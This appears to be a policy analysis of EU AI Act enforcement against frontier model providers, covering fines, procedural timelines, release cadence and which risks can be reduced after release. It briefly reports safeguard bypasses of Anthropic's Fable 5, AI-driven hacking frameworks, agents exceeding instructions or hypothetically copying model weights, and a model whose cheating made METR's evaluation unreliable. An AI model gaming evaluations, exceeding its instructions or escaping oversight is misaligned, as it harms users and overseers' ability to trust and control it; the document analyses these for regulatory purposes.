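The Commission can fine a provider without first requesting corrective measures. If a provider negligently failed to report a serious incident, for example, the Commission could open proceedings over that failure alone. It can also demand documents and test models before it opens proceedings, so much of the investigation may already be complete by then.

If the Commission still suspects an infringement, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider can see the Commission's file only after that. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Only its outside lawyers and experts can see the rest, except for internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board and the scientific panel, which no one on the provider's side can see. Any of these lawyers or experts who takes a job with the provider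 or a competitor during the investigation or within three years after it must tell the Commission.

The provider has at least 21 days to answer the findings in writing. It can ask for an extension before the deadline expires, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The answer may have up to 50 pages of 4,700 characters each, or roughly 39,000 English words, excluding supporting evidence. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing, which companies can request in competition cases.

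The Commission then either imposes a fine or closes the case. The regulation sets no deadline for this decision, so the total length of a case is hard to predict. The amount of any fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. Under the European Commission's text of Article 101, the Commission must also take into account any binding commitments and commitments under the Code.

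A provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which includes the General Court. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. If an infringement ends on 1 June 2027 and the Commission requests information about it on 1 June 2030, the five years start again and run until 1 June 2035. A further request in 2034 would restart them once more, but the period would still end on 1 June 2037, because it cannot run for more than ten years after the infringement ends. Time spent in court does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period too.

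Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that a separate draft regulation on proceedings about AI systems lists six investigative steps that restart the five-year period for imposing fines. The rules for models list four such steps.

### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical start-up and on a company roughly the size of Alphabet, for which Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion.

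| | Large provider | Small provider |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide turnover | €300 billion | €40 million |
| 3% of turnover | €9 billion | €1.2 million |
| Ceiling | €9 billion | €15 million |
| Ceiling as a share of turnover | 3% | 37.5% |

The maximum fine is proportionally much harsher for the start-up. Most other fines under the Act are capped for small companies at the lower of the two amounts, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate, so the start-up is unlikely to lose more than a third of its annual turnover for a minor breach.

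For a large provider, the ceiling equals about 11 days of turnover. It may be a smaller share of current turnover for a fast-growing company, because the calculation uses the previous year's figure. If turnover rises from €10 billion to €30 billion in a year, the ceiling in the second year is €300 million, or 1% of that year's turnover. Christoph notes that the EU's maximum fines are higher under its data protection law (4%) and the Digital Services Act (6%).

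Losing access to the EU market could cost a company much more than a fine. If a company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, losing all its EU sales for 55 days would reduce its turnover by as much as the maximum fine. A company might accept the risk of a fine to release a model ahead of its rivals, but an early withdrawal would be much harder to absorb.

### Industry's objections to the procedure

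The Commission published the draft procedural regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April (PPC Land, 2026). In *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), the law firm CMS advised model providers to consider responding because the draft combined broad powers of access with tightly structured rights of defence. The final version entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026), eight days after the Commission's powers began.

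CCIA Europe's requests had mixed results:

| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | CCIA Europe's request | Final text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | Exceptions on request | 50 pages |
| Interim measures | Allowed | Remove them, or add a right to be heard and proof of a "direct and immediate" risk | Allowed, without these additions |
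| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only for significant new evidence | "At any time" removed, but the list of reasons remains open-ended |
| Outside experts | No formal right to object | A right to object | Provider may submit reasoned objections |
| Logs of the Commission's tests | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | No such power | Provider may have to disable logging |
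| Disclosure of information claimed as confidential | One week to object | Extensions for large or complex cases | One week to object |
| Limitation period after an investigative step | Starts again | Pauses and then resumes | Starts again |

The request for four weeks was reasonable, since competition law gives companies that long. A provider knows its own documents, but it may need time to examine test results from the Commission's experts and perhaps repeat the tests. Three weeks could be too short for that if the Commission refused an extension. But if the model stays on sale during the case, a longer deadline prolongs the risk to the public.

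AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that a provider could not contest the terms of access to its model before having to comply, PPC Land reports. It cited the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The final text adds no way to do so. A provider that considers a demand for its model's weights excessive would have to ask a court to suspend it, or refuse and risk a fine.

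CCIA Europe's complaint about the missing right to be heard on interim measures is weaker than its argument about the legal basis, because Article 94 of the Act already gives providers that right and an implementing regulation cannot take it away. CCIA Europe also warned that stopping a model could disrupt the many products built on it. This is a good reason for caution when thousands of businesses already use the model, but a much weaker one before release, when few customers depend on it. An interim measure would therefore do the least damage before release, although the Commission usually has less evidence then than at any later stage.

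### The threat of a recall

On 11 September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report that Cornelißen cites. Regnier also said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely, but notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility in public in connection with specific incidents.

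In October, Henna Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the Commission was ready to "take all necessary steps" to enforce the Act, according to Euronews, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). But no order had followed by 4 December.

A recall would have been a poor response to the summer's break-ins because at least one of the models involved was for research only and not on the market. The Commission could not request better safeguards under Article 93 because it had not evaluated a model. It could have sought binding commitments on how the companies run future tests, and it still can.

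The Commission could also try to fine OpenAI for failing to report the attack on RubyGems, if it can show that the reporting duty applied to models in testing. It is reportedly preparing to open formal proceedings. Once it does, Article 5(3), read literally, would bar it from ordering interim measures against OpenAI in those proceedings.

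## How long a case takes and how many releases it spans

No case against a model provider has yet run from first suspicion to final decision, so any figure for how long one takes is an estimate. The estimate is based on the few waiting periods set by law, the timing of the Commission's first steps in 2026, and the timing of its cases against online platforms. Whether that length is a problem depends on how quickly companies replace their models.

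### How often the companies release models

The table lists three companies' main releases in 2025 and 2026, meaning new versions of each company's most capable general line. It leaves out small, audio and image models. The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* confirm several of them. *Anthropic's large language models*, on systems-analysis.ru, gives exact dates for Anthropic up to June 2026. Google's dated changelog for developers covers all but its last two releases in the table, and the dates for those two come from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models.

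| Company | Main releases in 2025 | Main releases in 2026 | Median interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | GPT-5.3-Codex (5 February), GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (23 April), GPT-5.6 Sol (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) | 56 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Opus 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Mythos Preview (7 April), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June) | 67 days |
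| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 July), 3.7 Flash (13 August), 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini 4 Argon (13 October), Carbon (28 October), Neon (18 November) | 41 days |

Google's median depends on whether to count the three Flash models that followed 3.5 Flash. Flash used to be the name of Google's cheaper models, but in May 2026 the company presented 3.5 Flash as its most intelligent model for coding and agents. Without the three later models, the median would be 91 days.

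Model releases sped up in late 2026. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, about one every 12 days. Anthropic also kept up its pace after June. An undated overview, *Anthropic models*, lists five newer Claude models: Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

A reasonable estimate is one main release per company every 56 days, the middle of the three medians. At that rate, the three companies together would release a model about every 19 days.

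Most of these releases are probably updates, in which the developer trains an existing base model further, usually at lower cost than pre-training. Developers rarely disclose which releases use a newly pre-trained base model, so version numbers are the best public clue, though a weak one. GPT-6 Astra came 392 days after GPT-5, Fable 5 came 383 days after Claude Opus 4, and Gemini 4 came 329 days after Gemini 3. By that measure, a new generation arrives about once a year, with several updates in between.

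For a few models, there is firmer evidence about whether a release uses a new base model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one underlying model with different safeguards. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it trained the model on more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas. This suggests a new base model but does not prove it.

### When a release counts as a new model

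Whether a release is a new base model or an update matters legally because most of the European Commission's powers concern a particular model. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run and including everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. The definition is this broad because techniques such as merging the parameters of several models make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

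A model remains the same model when its original provider modifies it, however much computation the provider uses. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 to teach it to write software. If a different company did the second step, it would become the provider of a new model, because it would have used more than a third of the original computation. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that this threshold applies only to companies that modify another provider's model. Their duties are limited to the modification.

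If GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 all came from the pre-training run behind GPT-5, the Commission would consider them one model. Its officials could then open a case about GPT-5.4 and continue it when GPT-5.5 came out, without having to show that the two are legally the same product.

The broad meaning can also make supervision harder, because a provider notifies the Commission once, when a model crosses the threshold, and could then release a series of much more capable updates without notifying it again. The Code partly fills this gap by requiring signatories to update the Model Report.

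Treating releases from the same training run as one model may also widen the grace period for models released before 2 August 2025, because the guidelines apply that period to those models' "entire lifecycle". Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.1 three days after the cut-off. If both came from the same run, Opus 4.1 shares Opus 4's 2027 deadline, as would any update built on that run in 2026.

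Taken literally, the guidelines would let a company's releases count legally as one model for many years, as long as it trained each new release from the existing parameters. The Commission would probably not accept this for a release that had little in common with the original model. The guidelines do not bind providers or courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

### Three calendars for one risk

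Suppose a company sells access to a hosted model. On Monday 1 February 2027, security researchers send the AI Office evidence that users can easily bypass the model's safeguards and have it attack power station control systems. The case could take three courses. The tables mark each duration as a legal minimum, an observed figure or an assumption. Some observed figures come from cases against the social network X and the app TikTok Lite under the Digital Services Act.

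In the urgent case, the Commission keeps the model off the market while it investigates:

| Date | Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 February 2027 | The Office receives the evidence | | |
| Tue 2 February | It requests test results and logs | 1 | Assumption |
| Tue 9 February | The provider replies | 7 | Assumption |
| Tue 16 February | The Commission orders the provider to stop offering the model | 7 | Assumption |
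| Tue 16 February | The provider switches the model off | 0 | Observed (Anthropic, June 2026) |
| | **Total** | **15** | |

The law sets no minimum time for any of these steps, because in an emergency the Commission can issue an order before hearing the provider. It could therefore act sooner if the researchers' evidence already pointed to an infringement.

In the cooperative case, the provider accepts that there is a problem and offers commitments:

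| Date | Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 February 2027 | The Office receives the evidence | | |
| Mon 15 February | It sends a formal request for information | 14 | Assumption |
| Mon 12 April | It has received and assessed the reply | 56 | Observed (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026), probably too short |
| Mon 26 July | The Commission makes the commitments binding | 105 | Observed (TikTok Lite) |
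| | **Total** | **175** | |

The 56 days run from 9 October 2026, when the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public, to 4 December, when the Commission was still assessing the replies. A complete assessment would therefore have taken longer.

In the contested case, the provider denies that its safeguards are inadequate. The Commission tests the model, orders better safeguards and then seeks a fine:

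| Date | Step | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 February 2027 | The Office receives the evidence | | |
| Mon 15 February | It sends a formal request for information | 14 | Assumption |
| Mon 12 April | It finds the reply insufficient | 56 | Observed (OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026), probably too short |
| Mon 5 July | It completes an evaluation | 84 | Assumption |
| Mon 19 July | The provider comments on the planned order | 14 | Legal minimum (10 working days) |
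| Mon 16 August | The Commission orders better safeguards and opens proceedings for a fine | 28 | Assumption |
| Fri 10 March 2028 | It sends preliminary findings | 207 | Observed (X) |
| Fri 31 March 2028 | The provider answers | 21 | Legal minimum |
| Fri 3 August 2029 | The Commission imposes a fine | 490 | Observed (X) |
| | **Total** | **914** | |

The 84 days for the evaluation allow four weeks to consult the AI Board and arrange access, four for the tests and four for the report. The total does not include time for a court challenge.

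The two minimum periods required by law add up to 35 of the 914 days. Disputes over confidential documents can add a week or two, but the Commission could shorten most of the case without a change in the law if it had the staff and the evidence.

### Counting the releases

At one main release every 56 days, the calendars span the following numbers of releases:

| Case | Length | Releases by the same company | Releases by all three companies |
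|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, until the order | 15 days | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Cooperative, until the commitments | 175 days | 3 | 9 |
| Contested, until the order | 196 days | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Contested, until the fine | 914 days | 16 | 49 |

OpenAI's actual count was three main releases in the 175 days up to 17 November 2026, which matches the estimate. Google had six in the 175 days up to 18 November. A 914-day case that ended the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra would have begun in May 2024, four days after the release of GPT-4o.

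A long case may also outlast the model it concerns. Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 111 days after launching it. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google will send all requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026, 63 days after making Argon generally available. Other companies keep models for longer. OpenAI, for example, generally gives developers at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model.

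The Commission can still fine a company over a retired model because a fine punishes past conduct, but an order to withdraw that model would achieve nothing.

The result of the contested case depends mainly on how long the fining stage takes and on what counts as a release:

| Change to the contested case | Length | Releases by the same company |
|---|---|---|
| None | 914 days | 16 |
| Request sent on the first day | 900 days | 16 |
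| Evaluation takes 4 weeks | 858 days | 15 |
| Fining stage takes half as long as the case against X | 555 days | 10 |
| Google's median interval of 41 days | 914 days | 22 |
| Only new generations count, at one a year | 914 days | 2 or 3 |

The length of the fining stage has by far the largest effect on the date of the fine. Faster requests and evaluations would hardly change that date, but they would bring the order much sooner. With a request on the first day and a four-week evaluation, the order would come after 126 days, at about the company's second release instead of its third or fourth.

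How to count releases depends on the risk. If the danger comes from abilities the model gained in pre-training, it is better to count generations, of which there are two or three. If it comes from the safeguards, which a company can change with every update, all 16 releases matter.

### A slow case and a fast one under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act is a reasonable comparison because the Commission enforces it directly against large technology companies. Its rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and Christoph notes that none of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year. He adds that the officials in charge had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience with competition cases. These differences could make cases under the AI Act slower.

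The Commission sent X a request for information on 12 October 2023 and opened proceedings on 18 December. It issued preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. The fine came 718 days after proceedings opened, and other parts of the investigation were still open.

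The decision came late but was still useful, because X was still selling blue checkmarks. A frontier model changes more in two years than a checkmark does, so a decision that late could be less useful for a model. The X case may have taken longer than a simple one would, because it covered several subjects and the company fought it. A case about a single missing incident report should take much less time.

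TikTok Lite was a version of the video app that gave users points for watching videos and let them exchange the points for vouchers. TikTok launched it in France and Spain in April 2024 without first submitting the required risk assessment. On 17 April the Commission gave the company 24 hours to produce the assessment. On 22 April it opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards programme, and two days later TikTok suspended the programme. TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, and the Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August.

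The risk to users therefore ended a week after the first request, although the case lasted until August. A provider of a frontier model could likewise add safeguards or pause a product long before its commitments became binding, so the length of a cooperative case may overstate how long the public is at risk.

TikTok's case was unusually easy, though. The Commission only had to show that a document was missing, and TikTok lost little by giving up a small voucher scheme in two countries. A similar case could arise under the AI Act if a company released a model without notifying the Commission or assessing its risks. A dispute over whether existing safeguards are good enough would be harder to win in a week, and a company would defend its flagship model more stubbornly than TikTok defended its voucher scheme.

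Even urgent measures can take months in competition law. The Commission opened its investigation into Meta's treatment of rival AI assistants on WhatsApp on 4 December 2025 and ordered interim measures in June 2026, about six months later. If an urgent case against a model provider took that long, it would span about three of that provider's releases.

### The American restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

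The United States has shown that a government can stop a frontier model within days of its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received an export control directive that barred foreign nationals from both models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

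According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive came after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

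The restriction came three days after release, and access returned 19 days later. Anthropic released one other model in that time, Sonnet 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The case shows that a company can switch off a hosted model within hours, which confirms one entry in the urgent calendar. It is weaker evidence that the Commission could decide as fast. The American letter contained no detailed explanation of the security concern, and Anthropic says that at first it received only verbal evidence, whereas the Commission would have to give exact grounds and point to a probable infringement.

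Those requirements take time, but the American case shows their value. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including some of its competitors', could identify the same vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, the government took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people without making attacks much harder. A week of comparing it with other models might have prevented this.

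### Whether corrections carry over to later models

The best defence of slow supervision is that it corrects the company as well as the model. If the AI Office finds in 2027 that a company tests badly for cyber risks, the company should test its next ten models better. It would then matter less if the model under investigation was no longer available when the case ended.

The rules partly support applying the results of one case to later releases. A signatory's Framework applies to all its models, so a stricter risk tier or a better test procedure would apply to each new release. The European Commission also says in its guidelines that providers may be able to develop some safeguards once and use them for all their relevant models. Because updates are part of the original model's lifecycle, an order about a base model should also cover its later versions.

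Commitments are even more flexible, because Article 93 does not limit them to the model under investigation. A provider can offer to change how it tests or monitors all its future models. The Commission can also word a commitment so that it still applies after the product changes, as with TikTok's promise not to bring back its rewards under another name.

Anthropic's settlement with the American government covered both Fable 5 and later models. The new filter was a repair to Fable 5. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to later models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to share information about serious ways around its safeguards. These promises will outlast Fable 5, but they are voluntary and leave Anthropic some room to judge which models qualify.

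The Commission's compulsory powers are narrower because each applies to a specific model. Article 92 allows an evaluation of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and Article 93 allows the Commission to restrict, withdraw or recall "the model". The procedural regulation likewise lets the Commission reopen a closed case if the risks of "the general-purpose AI model concerned" change significantly. If a successor comes from a new pre-training run, the Commission would need a new evaluation before it could order better safeguards, even if the company had copied the old ones unchanged.

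Article 93 leaves out the duties in Article 55, so the Commission also has no clear power to order a company to improve its Framework. After an evaluation, the Commission could argue that better testing is a measure to reduce a systemic risk, but the company might reply that testing reveals a risk without reducing it. Commitments and the threat of a fine are therefore more promising than orders for improving a company's methods.

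Even a correction that legally applies to the next model may not work on it. A rule that testers must give a model a hundred attempts at each task would remain useful for years, but a filter against one way of getting past the safeguards could become useless as soon as users find another. Testing methods can also become outdated. METR found that cheating made its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable.

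A correction also can't help with models that have already been released. In the cooperative calendar, the company releases about three models before its commitments become binding, and it will have tested all three in the old way unless it changes its methods voluntarily. In the contested calendar, the company must review its Framework at least twice before the fine. By August 2029, the Commission might be penalising a method the company had abandoned long before, or one it had kept for 16 releases.

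The Commission could reduce this delay by negotiating testing methods first. In the power station example, it could ask the provider in February to commit to better tests for every model it releases from then on, while they continue to argue about the current one. The provider might agree, since better tests cost much less than withdrawing a model. When the Commission accepts the commitments, it should close only the part of the case about testing methods and keep the part about the current model open.

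## Which risks can still be reduced after release

A corrective order that takes six months can prevent most of the harm from some models but almost none from others, depending on how soon serious harm follows release and whether the provider can still change or withdraw the model. The AI Office would have time to test a chatbot that gradually made its users more dependent on it, and to negotiate with the provider. But only the provider can act fast enough if a model helps people break into companies in the first week after release.

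A provider can change a hosted model at any time because every request passes through its servers. Once it has published a model's weights, it controls only its own copy. Even switching off a hosted model can't undo harm that has already happened, such as hackers using the model to steal patient records.

| Case | How soon serious harm can follow | Can the provider change the model or take it back? | What a corrective measure leaves in place |
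|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with weak safeguards | Days | Yes, for all users at once | Whatever users have already obtained |
| Hosted model whose agents exceed their instructions | Minutes after an agent starts work | Yes, and it can stop running agents | Completed actions, and programs the agents have started |
| Open-weight model with dangerous abilities | Days for cyberattacks, probably months for biological weapons | Only the copies it still controls | Every copy already downloaded |
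| Model whose weights someone has stolen | Depends on the thief | Not the stolen copy | The stolen copy |

### A hosted model with weak safeguards

Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a well-documented example of reducing a risk after release. The model returned 19 days after it was shut down, with a new filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that users who try the forbidden technique now get a weaker model. Repairs can be much quicker, as when OpenAI fixed two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day.

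Such repairs are never final. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Amazon's researchers still got past them within days. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a method that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities. A useful corrective measure would therefore set a deadline for repairs instead of prescribing one filter. For example, it could require a provider to fix any serious bypass within five working days and to suspend the affected function until then.

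The provider also needs to find out who used a bypass before it was fixed. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days, partly for this purpose. If attackers had used a bypass for three months before anyone noticed, the records from the first two months would be gone.

Some attackers reach hosted models through middlemen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned on 24 November about "illegal API resellers", who sell access to commercial models. A provider can close a reseller's accounts, but the reseller may open new ones. If the provider improves its filter, the improvement also works on resold access, because the requests still reach the provider's servers. It does not stop an attacker from switching to a model with weaker safeguards.

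Withdrawing the model stops all misuse of it, but also all legitimate use. A manager at the security firm Black Duck told ITPro that security chiefs had become wary of depending on models that can vanish from the market. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one benefit of open-weight models is that providers cannot change or retire them once they are in use. Frequent withdrawals could therefore push customers towards open-weight models, which their providers cannot repair after release. If a repair takes only days, suspending the dangerous function is usually better than withdrawing the model.

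### A hosted model whose agents exceed their instructions

Agents can cause harm without a malicious user, and their behaviour depends heavily on where they are deployed. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine. After some improvements, it did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters. They argue that the Act tacitly assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is a poor assumption for agents.

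The quickest remedy is to limit what agents may do. A provider can cut off their internet access or require a person to approve every payment and deletion, and it can make these changes to its own products within hours. Many customers, however, run agents on their own computers and use the provider's servers only for the model's answers. The provider cannot remove these agents' tools, but it can stop the agents by refusing their requests to the model, because they need a new answer for each step.

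Programs that an agent has already started keep running after it is stopped, and the provider cannot cancel emails or payments that have gone through. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system can itself do damage. Except in an emergency, an order to stop an agent should give customers time to take over unfinished work. If an agent has copied the model's weights to an outside computer, switching off the provider's servers does not stop that copy, and the situation resembles a theft of the weights.

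Retraining the model so that it no longer oversteps takes longer, and the result is hard to check. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 200,000 ends in a break-in or destroyed data, which makes five serious incidents a day. There would be 35 incidents if the company restricted the agents within a week, and 980 if it waited 196 days for an order, as in the contested calendar. A test of 300 tasks would have only about a 0.15% chance of catching even one such incident.

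The AI Office will therefore learn more from a provider's monitoring of real use than from its own tests. The most valuable commitments would cover how the provider watches its agents, how quickly it must stop them and which actions always need a person's approval.

### An open-weight model with dangerous abilities

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights on a Monday, and on Friday the Commission requests that the company withdraw the model from the EU market. The company can delete the files from its website the same day, but everyone who downloaded them still has a working copy. Some will have put copies on other sites or made smaller versions that run on cheaper computers. The company has no list of these people and no way to disable their copies. Article 93 is directed at the provider, so the request does not bind the people who downloaded the model.

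A withdrawal also applies only in the EU. The company could keep offering the model elsewhere, and someone in Lyon could download it from a server in Singapore or use it through a foreign hosting service. Within the EU, cloud companies would probably stop offering the model and cautious businesses would stop using it, but criminals would have no reason to stop. The withdrawal would thus reduce legitimate use more than misuse, and could take a useful tool away from people who defend networks.

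Safeguards offer little protection once a model's weights are published. The provider can no longer filter requests or ban users, and AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse. Attackers may not need to undo it. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers tried again a few times. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

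Attackers already use such models. Martin writes that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC attributes the attackers' low costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks (programs that direct a model through an attack) combined with cheap open models or resold access. Attackers reportedly used Artex, the framework that currently gets the most attention, against the European Commission in October, disrupting payroll, leave requests and other staff services for more than ten days (Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026)). Artex is not a general-purpose AI model, so the Commission could not use Article 93 against it.

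The attackers have so far exploited no new weaknesses, which has limited the damage. The NCSC says that ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen. It also finds the frameworks easy to detect, though later ones may be stealthier. Better defences are therefore far more effective against these attacks than withdrawing a model would be.

The Commission could still seek commitments from the company on how it tests its next model and whether it publishes the weights. A fine for poor risk management might also deter other developers. Neither measure would affect the copies already in circulation.

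### What the Code asks before a provider publishes weights

The main protection against a dangerous open-weight model is the provider's own decision before publication. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets signatories publish weights if they complete the usual risk assessment and find the risks acceptable. But the safeguards must suit the way the provider plans to distribute the model and withstand deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove them by further training. A provider of an open-weight model therefore cannot rely on a filter that runs only on its own servers.

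One option the Code mentions is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. This should work better for biology than for hacking, because finding and repairing software faults requires much of the knowledge needed to exploit them. Another option is to let vetted users try the model first and keep the weights private in the meantime.

Christoph does not name the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models among the Code's signatories. If these developers place such models on the EU market, the Act still requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if they publish the models under an open licence.

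Even the Act may not cover some biological models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that designs proteins. Anyone can download its smallest version, while the larger ones are available only through an API with safety filters. The smallest version took about 10^24 operations to train, ten times the 10^23 at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose. But the guidelines also expect such a model to generate language, and ESM3 generates proteins.

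Annex XIII of the Act, which sets the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input. But the Commission can designate only a model that already counts as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They subjectively estimate that the model could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they acknowledge that other researchers doubt such tools add much to the danger. If such tools do add much to it, the Commission would have no clear power under Article 93 to request ESM3's withdrawal, which would be ineffective anyway.

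### A model whose weights someone has stolen

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights gets a version without the provider's filters or monitoring. Withdrawing the official version would not affect the stolen one, and would deprive defenders of a model they may need to find software vulnerabilities before attackers do. The provider can still fix the gap in its own security, tell the authorities what the stolen model can do and warn the makers of vulnerable software.

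When weights are stolen rather than published, only one person or group has them at first. Running a frontier model takes expensive hardware, so a foreign intelligence service could make more use of a stolen model than a lone criminal could. The police might recover the weights before they spread, but nobody could be sure that no other copy existed. If the thief puts them online, the situation is the same as with any open-weight model, except that the developer never judged the model safe to publish.

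Supervision can do much more before a theft than after one. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. Measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a record of every device that stores them and watching for attempts to copy them. Some of these measures take months to install, so the Commission was sensible to ask about theft in its first requests, in August 2026.

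The Code exempts a model from these security duties if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. By the same reasoning, theft is most dangerous before open-weight models catch up with the stolen model.

### How quickly open-weight models catch up

The research group Epoch AI estimated on 16 October 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed models by six to seven months in cyber ability (*Open-weight models*). The leading open-weight model in its comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Lyptus Research also estimated a gap of about half a year (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*).

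| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated company networks, best open-weight model | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

The methods differ too much to tell whether the gap has widened since July, but their estimates are close enough to compare with the length of a case. In the contested calendar, the Commission orders better safeguards after 196 days, about six and a half months. By then, attackers may be able to use an open-weight model with roughly the same cyber ability instead. The order would still be worthwhile because it would keep the hosted model from adding to the risk, but it would have given the most protection during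 the months the Commission spent on the case.

The gap of six to seven months is an average and may not hold for an unusually large advance, such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. If it did hold, an open-weight equivalent would appear in October or November. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

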